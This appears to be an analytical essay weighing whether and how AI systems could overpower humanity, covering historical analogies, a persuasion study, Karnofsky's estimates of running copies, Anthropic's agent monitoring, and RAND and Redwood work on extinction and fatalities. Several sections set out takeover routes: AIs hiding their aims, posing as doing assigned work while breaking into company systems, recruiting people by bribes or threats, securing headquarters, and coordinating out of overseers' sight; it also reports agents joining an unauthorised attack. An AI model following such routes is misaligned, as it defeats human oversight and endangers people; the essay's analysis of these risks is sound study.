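Much of what helped Pizarro had nothing to do with his skill. In the 1520s an epidemic, probably smallpox that Europeans had brought to the Americas, killed the previous emperor and his heir. Atahualpa and his half-brother Huáscar then fought a civil war, which Atahualpa had just won when the Spaniards arrived. Peoples whom the Incas had conquered, such as the Cañari and the Huanca, gave the Spaniards food, porters and soldiers. More Spaniards came by sea. When a later Inca ruler, Manco, besieged Cuzco in 1536 with a huge army, about 200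 Spaniards held the city with the help of thousands of local allies.

Some Spanish expeditions also failed. Pizarro turned back twice before he conquered Peru. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and similar weapons, and only four of them reached Mexico. A list of conquests leaves out such failures, so we can't use it to work out how often a small force with a technological lead wins.

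Disease would be the hardest part of Pizarro's luck for an AI to replace, because no epidemic will weaken humanity at a convenient moment unless somebody causes one. Gaining allies depended on skill as well as luck. Pizarro found a divided country, but he also had to recognise the divisions and use them. People are divided today as well, and an AI could offer to help one government or company against another, perhaps without revealing its own aims.

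Human defenders would have an advantage that the Incas lacked, since people have been discussing a takeover by machines for decades. By 1536 the Incas had learned to trap Spanish horsemen in narrow passes and roll boulders down on them, but the Spaniards already held the capital.

### Cats and emus

Analogies from Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, suggest instead that greater intelligence can be of little help. In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the text of a talk, he asks how Stephen Hawking, the paralysed physicist, would have got an unwilling cat into a carrier. Hawking could have spent his career studying cat psychology and still not have persuaded it to get in. A strong, able-bodied genius would have to use force, where his intelligence wouldn't help him much and the cat could put up a good fight.

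Owners do get their cats to the vet, though, using towels, treats and closed doors, and Hawking could have asked one of his assistants to do it. A cat may win a particular struggle, but people decide where it lives and whether it has kittens. The example does show that an intelligent being without hands depends on others to act for it. This would be a less serious difficulty for an AI, because people are easier to bargain with than cats.

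Cegłowski also brings up the Emu War of 1932, partly as a joke. Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to clear emus from farmland because the birds scattered. The attempt was half-hearted, as the army sent only a major, two soldiers and two machine guns. When the authorities later paid a bounty for each bird, hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months. But hunting scattered, moving animals still took a lot of effort, even for people far cleverer than the emus, and humans are scattered over a much larger area.

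Cegłowski also argues that we shouldn't assume a superintelligence would want to conquer anything, since the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who lay around playing computer games. A superintelligence might indeed lack ambition, but a company that had spent billions of dollars on an AI would have little use for an idle one, and would probably retrain it until it pursued its tasks energetically. Idleness is therefore an unreliable protection, though an energetic AI wouldn't necessarily have aims that conflict with ours.

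### Persuading people

We now have direct evidence of how well AI can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. The AI and human persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI that was trying to change their mind, and then rated the proposal again. These conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. As a baseline, other participants chatted with an AI about something non-political.

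The human side included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The human side also included the 87 people who had done best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

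| Human persuaders | Change they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This may have helped slightly, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The highest estimate for any human, one of the coached debaters, was still four points below the AI's.

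The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit cut the checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

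In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

These are clear leads over skilled people, but nobody should mistake them for mind control. The average participant moved by about 13 points out of 100. When the researchers asked again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk to about 2 points and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Everyone was also being paid to take part, and the persuaders were strangers, so a friend or a family doctor might have done better. (The fading matters less for some purposes. Someone who talks a guard into opening a door needs the effect to last a minute.)

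The results bear on a prediction by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that some error is unavoidable in many real tasks because the world is partly random, and that humans already perform close to the best possible level. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at two such tasks, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

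*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change. It accepts that there are limits but sees no reason why they should lie at the human level. People once had only pundits to forecast politics, then found superforecasters, and then found that teams of superforecasters did better still. Treating today's best forecasts as the limit would be like timing the fastest human runner and concluding that nothing can go faster.

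Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test the prediction exactly as Narayanan and Kapoor stated it, because changing an opinion about policy is not acting against your own interest, and giving away part of a £1 bonus barely counts. The tie between the AI and trained people at human speed even fits the idea that a good debater's short messages are already about as persuasive as such messages get. But an AI doesn't have to write at human speed, so trained people are not near the limit of how persuasive a whole conversation can be.

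A failed prediction would not refute most of Narayanan and Kapoor's position. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say the core of their thesis is an account of how AI and society affect each other, not any specific impact AI might have.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment," and say that power, rather than intelligence, determines what AI does to the world. Humans have become far more powerful over the past few thousand years because they built tools and institutions, while their brains have changed little. A fair comparison would therefore be between people with all their technology, including other AI, and an AI with only the power it was given or managed to take.

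They also think that intelligence is too poorly defined to measure on a single scale. The AI Futures Project has a good answer to this, borrowed from a tongue-in-cheek 2017 paper that "proves" no machine can be larger than a human, since "large" might mean tall, heavy or wide. A jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. However, this doesn't answer the point about power, because a more intelligent system still needs resources to act.

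Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, that "smarter than humans" means little until someone says at what. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly adds that engineers always face trade-offs, and that a mind built to do everything will do each thing worse than a specialised one.

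As Bales and colleagues say, the skills that matter are those that help an AI gain power. Researchers can measure a lead in some of these skills separately, as they have for persuasion, so they don't need a single overall scale. A general AI could also have such a lead even if its generality made it worse at particular tasks than a specialized program. It might play worse chess than a dedicated chess program, for example, but it would only have to beat its human opponent, and it could always run the chess program.

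Kelly is more convincing when he criticizes "thinkism", his name for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. Like Amodei, he thinks scientists also need data, which counts against any plan that depends on a scientific breakthrough. But many plans don't depend on one. Pizarro brought no new science to Peru, and a hacker or a swindler can do a great deal with existing techniques. Kelly does expect AI to speed up research significantly, and he considers a runaway superintelligence highly unlikely but not impossible.

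Cegłowski makes a related point with the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, whose castaways include a brilliant professor but can't build a boat. He says Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make another microchip if they were stranded on a desert island. Their ability depends on mines, factories, suppliers and other people's knowledge.

This is the critics' best argument, because an AI would depend on the same things. But unlike someone on a desert island, it would run in a data centre in the middle of an industrial civilisation, and could read that civilisation's books and buy its goods for as long as people let it. An open conflict would put those supplies at risk, so an AI that needed them would have a strong reason to avoid conflict until it had secured its own supplies or could control the people who provided them.

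### From skill to resources

The LessWrong post *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* gives examples of people turning intelligence into power. One is Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, who is supposed to have run a drug empire from a Mexican prison. Commenters reply that his brother ran it and that associates brought Guzmán suitcases of cash to bribe the staff. On this account, he succeeded because he was already rich and well connected. The post also mentions Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator who persuaded two armed bank robbers over the phone to surrender. But another commenter points out that robbers surrounded by police usually have good reasons to surrender.

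A better example from the same discussion is Sergey Nechayev, a nineteenth-century Russian revolutionary. While imprisoned in a fortress, he persuaded his guards to join his cause, and they put him in touch with a terrorist group outside. This gained him resources he had lacked, but he still died in prison.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend audits, continuous monitoring and giving an AI system access only to what its task requires. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are useful while AI is close to the human level, but doubts that they would hold against something much more capable. Its reply quotes a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will probably protect you unless your enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, in which case nothing will. But Mossad has a state's money and agents as well as skill, so the joke is about an attacker that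 already has great resources.

An AI may get much of its access without any attack. The AI Futures Project points to a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and to contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. An AI that already writes its users' letters and has their account passwords starts from a much better position than Nechayev, who had to win over his guards before they would carry a letter.

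## How speed and numbers could make up for modest ability

An AI might not need to be more skilled than people to overthrow humanity if enough copies of it ran at once. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued this in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines AI systems that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer, about as well as that person, and assumes for the sake of argument that they cooperate to overthrow humanity. He thinks they could succeed in five steps.

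1. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, just as Microsoft spent far more on developing Windows than anyone spends on running a copy.
2. When training ends, the developer therefore has enough hardware to run a huge number of copies.
3. The copies do paid work, and the money buys or rents more hardware.
4. Some copies look for ways to run AI more efficiently, so the same hardware holds more of them.
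5. The population comes to rival humanity in numbers and wealth, and secures places where people can't switch it off.

Karnofsky compares this population to skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as we are, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming even if nobody on the other planet was a genius.

### Counting the copies

The second step is a division. Computing work comes in operations, which are single additions or multiplications, so

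copies running for a year = training compute / (operations per second for each copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky takes his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing power advanced AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumes that the first human-level AI arrives around 2036, takes 10³⁰ operations to train and needs 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million copies for a year, which he rounds to 300 million. By his comparison, that is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

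A copy could also work more hours than an employee. A full-time job takes up about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so 300 million copies running day and night could do the work of about 1.3 billion full-time employees, if they got as much done per hour.

The developer could instead run fewer copies at a higher speed. Three million copies thinking a hundred times as fast as a person would need roughly the same computing power as 300 million at human speed. The faster copies would be more useful for work in which each step depends on the last, such as finding a fault in a program, because extra workers can't start a step until the previous one is done. But hardware limits how fast any single copy can run, and even a fast copy would have to wait for physical processes such as the growth of a cell culture.

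Both of Karnofsky's inputs are guesses. He assumes that running the AI takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. Using that estimate and changing nothing else would cut his figure to about 32 million copies. He says that adopting all of the report's central assumptions would instead raise his figure, though the AI would then arrive later.

### The same calculation with today's computers

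Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing used for AI, still listed Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run in September 2026. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At Karnofsky's running cost, that gives

5 × 10²⁶ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 160,000 copies

This is 2,000 times fewer copies than in Karnofsky's scenario, or one for every 50,000 people. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would reach 10³⁰ operations in 2030, well before Karnofsky's date. However, more than a year passed after Grok 4's release in July 2025 without a larger known training run. Either growth has slowed or developers no longer publish enough for outsiders to tell. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* already labels several of its estimates "speculative".

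The figure of 160,000 also understates what a large developer could run. It spreads the training compute over a whole year, but if training took three months, the same chips could run four times as many copies at once. Companies also own or rent many chips they don't use for the final training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025. At the efficiency Epoch AI assumes for OpenAI's chips, all of them together could run about 4 million copies at once, though OpenAI would have to stop its research and cut off its customers.

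### What a copy costs to run

The answer depends as much on the cost of running the model as on the size of the training run, and the running cost is harder to estimate.

| Operations per second for each copy | Copies after a run of 10³⁰ | Copies after a run of 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 32 billion | 16 million |
| 10¹³ | 3.2 billion | 1.6 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 320 million | 160,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 32 million | 16,000 |
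| 10¹⁶ | 3.2 million | 1,600 |

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* shows how much such an estimate depends on the method. It starts with the roughly 19 trillion tokens a day that OpenAI's model GPT-5 produced. A token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word. A person thinking at a typical speed of 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing GPT-5's daily output by that figure gives about 80 million workers.

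But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person to do the same job. On software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, it typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for what takes a human an hour. That rate gives an estimate of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It also tried a common estimate of the human brain's computing speed, 10¹⁵ operations per second, and got only about 100,000 workers from the same chips.

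These workers can do only the tasks that AI can already do, so OpenAI doesn't have 7 million human-level copies. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 would therefore use between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations for each second of human work. Karnofsky's guess of 10¹⁴ is near the top of that range.

Judging by the same figures, today's systems aren't always much faster than people. At 100 tokens a second, GPT-5 would take between 17 minutes and almost three hours to do work that takes a person an hour.

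A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* found another way to check the gap between training and running. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens it learns from. Producing one token takes about 2 × N. If a developer spends as much on running a model as on training it, N cancels out and the model can produce about 3 × D tokens. A bigger model costs more to train and more to run, so size alone doesn't increase the number of copies. The commenter expected the gap to stop growing once developers ran short of new text. (The rule fits poorly when a model learns by attempting tasks, since it then has to produce a great deal of text during training.)

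Developers have also found that a model often gives better answers if it works on them for longer, but this makes it more expensive to run. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this change could profoundly affect how governments deal with AI. The version published by Forethought cites Amodei's 2024 estimate that the chips used to train a leading model could run "millions" of copies. If each copy needs a hundred times as much computing, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* raises the same problem for Karnofsky's scenario, and considers what would happen if the first human-level systems cost as much to run as the most expensive version of o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

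On the other hand, the cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached that level. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the fall at about 13-fold a year since 2023. If all of that came from needing fewer operations, chips that could run 160,000 copies would be able to run about 2 million a year later. Some of it probably comes from cheaper chips. Even so, a human-level AI that was at first too expensive to run in large numbers might stay that way for only a year or two.

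### Thirty thousand agents at one company

AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, already work in large numbers. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers employ very roughly 10,000 people in total, so the agents on this one platform may outnumber them all.

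Anthropic says its AI, Claude, doesn't yet operate fully autonomously in any area of research and development the company measured, so these agents are not equivalent to 30,000 human-level workers. Anthropic also doesn't say how much computing power each agent uses, so we can't tell from the number of agents which row of the table is right.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude an open-ended safety research problem and a forum where they could share findings. The copies closed 97% of a gap in performance, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The copies worked for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Two people working normal hours would manage about 80 hours in a week. Some of the difference may therefore have come from the copies putting in ten times as much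 work, which is the advantage Karnofsky has in mind.

More workers help less when some of the work has to wait for people. If AI speeds up a fraction p of a job by a factor s, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a project that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. If AI does 90% of a project a thousand times faster and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole project goes only 9.9 times faster. Human review of code has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. People can remove that bottleneck by reviewing less, and competition gives them a reason to.

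### Money, chips and power

Whether the copies could pay for their own growth also depends on how much computing power each one needs. The largest data centre Epoch AI knows of cost $35 billion and has the computing power of 700,000 H100s, which works out to about $50,000 per H100. A copy that needs 10¹⁴ operations per second would use about $20,000 of this hardware. If it did the work of an employee on $60,000 a year, it would earn that back in about four months, before electricity and other costs. A copy that needs 10¹⁶ operations per second would use $2 million of hardware, and hiring the employee would make more sense.

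The supply of chips could limit the number of copies, even if they were profitable. With today's hardware, 300 million copies at Karnofsky's running cost would fill about 180 data centres of that size. The data centres would cost about $6 trillion and draw about 200 gigawatts, roughly two fifths of average electricity use in the United States. Chips will improve by 2036, but factories and power stations take years to build, and the copies would compete with paying customers for the chips and electricity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold.

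Karnofsky suggests that the copies could earn money from research and from trading in financial markets. But a new drug or machine earns little until people have built it, tested it and got it approved. Traders profit largely by noticing things before others do, which millions of identical traders can't all do. Few organisations could use a million new employees, let alone hundreds of millions. The copies could more quickly sell software, or work that firms already buy from remote staff, but wages for that work would fall as more copies offered to do it.

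All of this makes a sudden leap to hundreds of millions of independent, wealthy AIs hard to believe. It weakens the general argument less, because the copies don't have to finance their own growth. If the copies are useful, companies and governments will pay for the chips to run more of them, and everyone will welcome the growth.

### Somewhere people can't switch it off

Karnofsky admits that people could still cut the power, which makes things harder for the AIs. He says an open rebellion would fail if people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. He therefore thinks the AIs would need an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers, do research and eventually build weapons.

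AIs might use bribes, threats or honest offers to recruit people who would rent buildings and servers in their own names. They might also break into the computers of the company running them and make it look as if they were doing their assigned work. If people kept AI scarce, a single escaped copy could rent computing power and multiply. Karnofsky describes this situation with Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

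Each route includes a stage when the AIs are weak and people could discover them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so these companies can also notice strange activity and shut off the hardware.

Governments may make it easier for AIs to secure the kind of headquarters Karnofsky describes. If two rival powers believed that human-level AI would decide which of them dominated the century, they would probably keep their best systems in guarded sites with independent power supplies and staff sworn to secrecy, to keep each other out. But a site designed to survive a foreign attack would also be hard for anyone else to shut down, and AIs inside it would have much of what they need for a headquarters without having recruited anyone.

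Besides avoiding being switched off, the AIs would have to replace the people who keep them running. One commenter under the LessWrong copy argues that defeating humanity would be pointless if the power stations then failed. The AIs would first need an army of robots to run them, which would be hard to build in secret. Another replies that the AIs wouldn't need to replace the whole economy, because they could use existing chips and scrap metal for decades while they rebuilt. The first commenter answers that machines break, and that even minimal power, transport and repair would take many thousands of roughly humanoid robots.

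AIs that depended on people in this way could still take over, since a conqueror can leave the people who run the power stations alive and in their jobs.

### Whether the copies would act together

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs would cooperate, so his argument can't be evidence that they would. Copies of one model have an obvious reason to cooperate, because they come from the same training. If training gave one of them a harmful aim, it may well have given the others the same aim.

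Sharing an aim doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. Two brothers who each want to be king are enemies because they want the same thing. Copies of an AI would agree if they all wanted the world to be a certain way, but not if each wanted power for itself. They would also have different instructions and information, and some would be working for rival companies.

The AIs would also need to trust each other. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay expects companies to use AI to oversee their AIs, and doubts that systems with different owners could plot together. Karnofsky had suggested that AIs could email each other. The commenter asks what would stop a human from reading the mailbox, or from posing as an AI and asking about the plan. Any method that lets one AI verify another's intentions may also let people verify them.

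Karnofsky replied that nobody should take effective oversight for granted, and that he was only asking what AIs could do if they aimed to defeat humanity. That is a fair defence of a conditional claim, but it doesn't establish how likely cooperation is.

According to Anthropic, an automated monitor currently checks every action by the agents before they carry it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a human. This arrangement is sensible because people could never read everything that 30,000 agents do. But if the monitors were AI models with the same faults as the agents, they might miss the same things. METR found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined in an unauthorised attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, so the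 danger isn't purely hypothetical.

### Whether other AIs would side with people

One objection is that if many companies and governments have AI, perhaps no single system could overpower the rest. Karnofsky calls this reasonable for many stories about AI. But he argues that it fails if AIs in general have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate against them, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of AIs compared with that of people.

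The reply is correct, but its conclusion depends on the "if". The hostile models might all come from one developer. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used more computing power than any of its rivals and about 28% of what the five largest developers used, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that those five together probably had less than half of the world's total. A revolt by OpenAI's models alone would therefore probably have started with less than about a seventh of the world's AI computing power, and people could have used much of the rest against it.

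Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether a hostile AI could wait quietly until it was strong enough. If it waited for years, developers would build other powerful AIs, some of which might oppose it, and it would probably give itself away if it tried to stop them. This pressure to act early gives people a better chance of catching an attempt made before the AIs have the numbers they need.

But different developers' AIs could go wrong in similar ways, since companies use similar methods and hire each other's staff. AIs that disagreed about everything else might still prefer a deal among themselves to continued human control. Another commenter points out that slave revolts have usually failed, even when the slaves had strong reasons to unite. The revolt that began in Haiti in 1791 succeeded, but partly because the French, Spanish and British were fighting over the colony and recruited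 former slaves.

Rival governments could create a similar opening. Each would want to build and arm large numbers of AIs before the other did, and whichever fell behind would be tempted to skip safety tests to catch up. In a crisis, either government might refuse to switch off its AIs even with good reason to suspect them, because they would be its main defence against the other side's AIs.

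## How much power each grade of catastrophe would need

An AI revolt that failed could still kill millions of people, so an AI would need less power to cause a disaster than to win. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, calls the power needed to win a decisive strategic advantage, which is Bostrom's term for the world-dominating lead that Benthall granted for the sake of argument. A major strategic advantage is a lead large enough to cause a catastrophe, whether or not the AI could rule anything afterwards.

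### Destroying and dominating

The United States and Russia each have a major strategic advantage. Either could kill tens of millions of people with nuclear weapons, but neither can dominate the world, because the other would retaliate. An AI that wanted to dominate would also have to survive retaliation, and it would have to keep its power stations running and stop anyone from building a rival AI indefinitely. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* suggests that domination may require "unassailability by existing or future attacks". An attacker who only wants to destroy needs to succeed once. If an AI wrecked civilisation and its own data centres, the catastrophe would still have happened, even though the AI would control nothing.

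Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe is also low. He counts anything that seriously damages human well-being worldwide and kills at least ten million people. The forecasting tournament's definition requires 800 million deaths, eighty times as many. The First World War passed Sotala's threshold with the technology of 1914. A major strategic advantage therefore covers a wide range of power, and an AI at the bottom of that range might be unable to kill a large share of humanity.

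How much ability an AI would need for either advantage depends on what everyone else can do. EA Forum notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough today. Sotala makes a similar point about biological attacks, which are less dangerous in a world with better defences. People can therefore make a catastrophe harder to cause by improving their defences, even as AI becomes more capable.

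Like Bengio, he thinks an AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to be this dangerous. It would only need what he calls crucial capabilities, such as skill at manipulating people, cyberwarfare or biological warfare, and a test of its general ability might not reveal them.

Such an AI might not have to escape. Sotala lists several reasons why its makers could release it voluntarily. They might want to make money or keep up with a competitor, or they might be terrorists. They might believe that the AI deserves freedom, or be confident that it is safe. Someone close to death might release an AI hoping it would find a cure.

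Sotala points out that an AI might rebel even if it expected to fail, because it felt pressure to act before rival AIs caught up. Suppose an AI thinks a rebellion has a 10% chance of succeeding today but only a 3% chance next year, when a rival will have overtaken it. If it is going to rebel at all, it should do so today, even though it will probably fail. It might also have a more modest goal than taking over the world, such as gaining enough independence to defend itself against other AIs. In a scenario he calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", several weak systems rebel for reasons like these and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

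An AI with a 90% chance of failure also has reasons to hold back. Its developers would probably delete it if it failed, and it might do better by offering them a deal. A failed revolt would also warn everyone else, but Sotala is more worried that the damage would make governments less able to cooperate and plan, so the next AI to go out of control could do even more harm.

### RAND's attempt to rule out extinction

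Killing everyone is much harder than killing ten million people. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025 by three researchers at the American think tank RAND, examines whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The researchers hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

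The researchers examined nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the ways they thought AI might contribute to a nuclear war. A government might build AI into its chain of command, an AI might deceive the people making the decision, or it might gain control of the weapons without permission. But even if an AI launched all of the roughly 12,000 warheads that nine countries own, Vermeer's team thinks some people would survive. The warheads couldn't hit everybody or contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

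Vermeer's team was less reassuring about disease, judging that engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they reached. But some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the threat. An AI would have to find and kill them too, after most of the people running its power stations and data centres had died. According to The Sociable, the researchers couldn't determine whether humanity was likely to end this way, but they couldn't rule it out.

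Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, in the team's view, because people could move towards the poles. However, some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries, and enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The researchers accept that this is a true extinction threat and may refute their hypothesis, but say it is unclear what AI would contribute. The main obstacle is the quantity, because an AI would have to organise the production of hundreds of millions of tonnes and keep governments from finding out.

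Scientists have caught much smaller offenders. In 2018 they reported that somebody was again emitting a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, and the following year they traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of it to eastern China. (The emissions had begun to rise about five years before the first report, so this kind of monitoring can be slow.)

The RAND researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by these routes:

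1. The aim of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't discover its plan.
4. The ability to keep running when nobody is left to maintain it.

The team thinks an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. But Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

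A separate RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from hostile AI control. Taking them over would give an AI some control over the physical world, but wouldn't necessarily let it survive without people.

The RAND researchers also note that an attacker could combine several methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. So an AI might not need any single method that could kill everyone. It would still have to keep itself running during the collapse, and a combined attack might make that harder.

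### Control before killing

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about such dangers, thinks the RAND team asked the wrong question. Its *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that a superintelligence needn't limit itself to the three routes the team examined. The more important objection is that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's nine million people.

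A conqueror may have to kill only this small percentage of people, but the percentage doesn't measure how much power it needs. By the time of the bombing, the German army had spent four days fighting its way into the country, and it threatened to destroy other cities next. The Dutch surrendered because of the force that Germany still had in reserve. Allied armies drove the Germans out five years later. An AI takeover is irreversible by definition, so it would require more than one surrender.

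The Existential Risk Observatory is right that extinction might be much easier after a takeover. An AI in control would have no deadline. It could openly build robots and power stations for centuries, until it no longer depended on people. A commenter on the critique replies that the RAND team deliberately limited its study to the means of killing everyone, so the objection is about a different question. That is a fair defense of the researchers, but it means their list of requirements describes only an AI that attacks while people are still in charge. If an AI already ruled, the main remaining question would be whether it wanted people dead, or cared whether they lived.

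The critique also points out that the question of extinction can obscure other serious dangers. The RAND report treats AI that deceives nuclear commanders, or gains unauthorised control over nuclear systems, as a serious risk. It sets these dangers aside only because some people would survive the war.

### Why a takeover might leave people alive

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has tried to estimate how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he wrote in 2025 and calls "pretty low-effort", he guesses that there would be a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years. He expects about half of the people now alive to die. That half is an average over possible futures, including some in which everyone dies and some in which hardly anyone does. (He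 counts it as death if an AI changes someone into a completely different person without their consent.)

Most of the extinction risk he estimates comes from industrial growth. AIs trying to get as much energy and material as possible might boil the oceans, or even take the Earth apart, and people would die as a side effect. The RAND researchers concluded that extinction would take an actor who intended it, but they were considering a world that people still controlled.

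Greenblatt thinks sparing people would probably delay these AIs' growth by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space. Even an AI that cared about people only slightly might accept those losses. It might care because of something it picked up in training, or because it expected to meet aliens who cared about people and would reward it for sparing them.

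Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motive at about 85%. He then allows a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be in a hurry, or be competing with each other so fiercely that none could afford the delay, or simply never get round to saving anyone. The chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is therefore

0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68

or roughly 70%. He adjusts this for the possibility that the AIs care a good deal about people, or don't want rapid growth. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

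A commenter on the notes accepts this way of reasoning but gives only a 10–15% chance that the AIs would care even slightly. Developers would have to train an AI very well to make it care about actual people and not some distorted substitute, and developers who did that well would probably have prevented the takeover too. If we replace Greenblatt's 85% with 15%, the result falls from 68% to 12%, and most people would probably die. However, training could also half succeed and produce an AI that was willing to seize power but not to kill everyone. The disagreement is almost entirely about the motives of an AI that doesn't exist, so neither estimate deserves much confidence.

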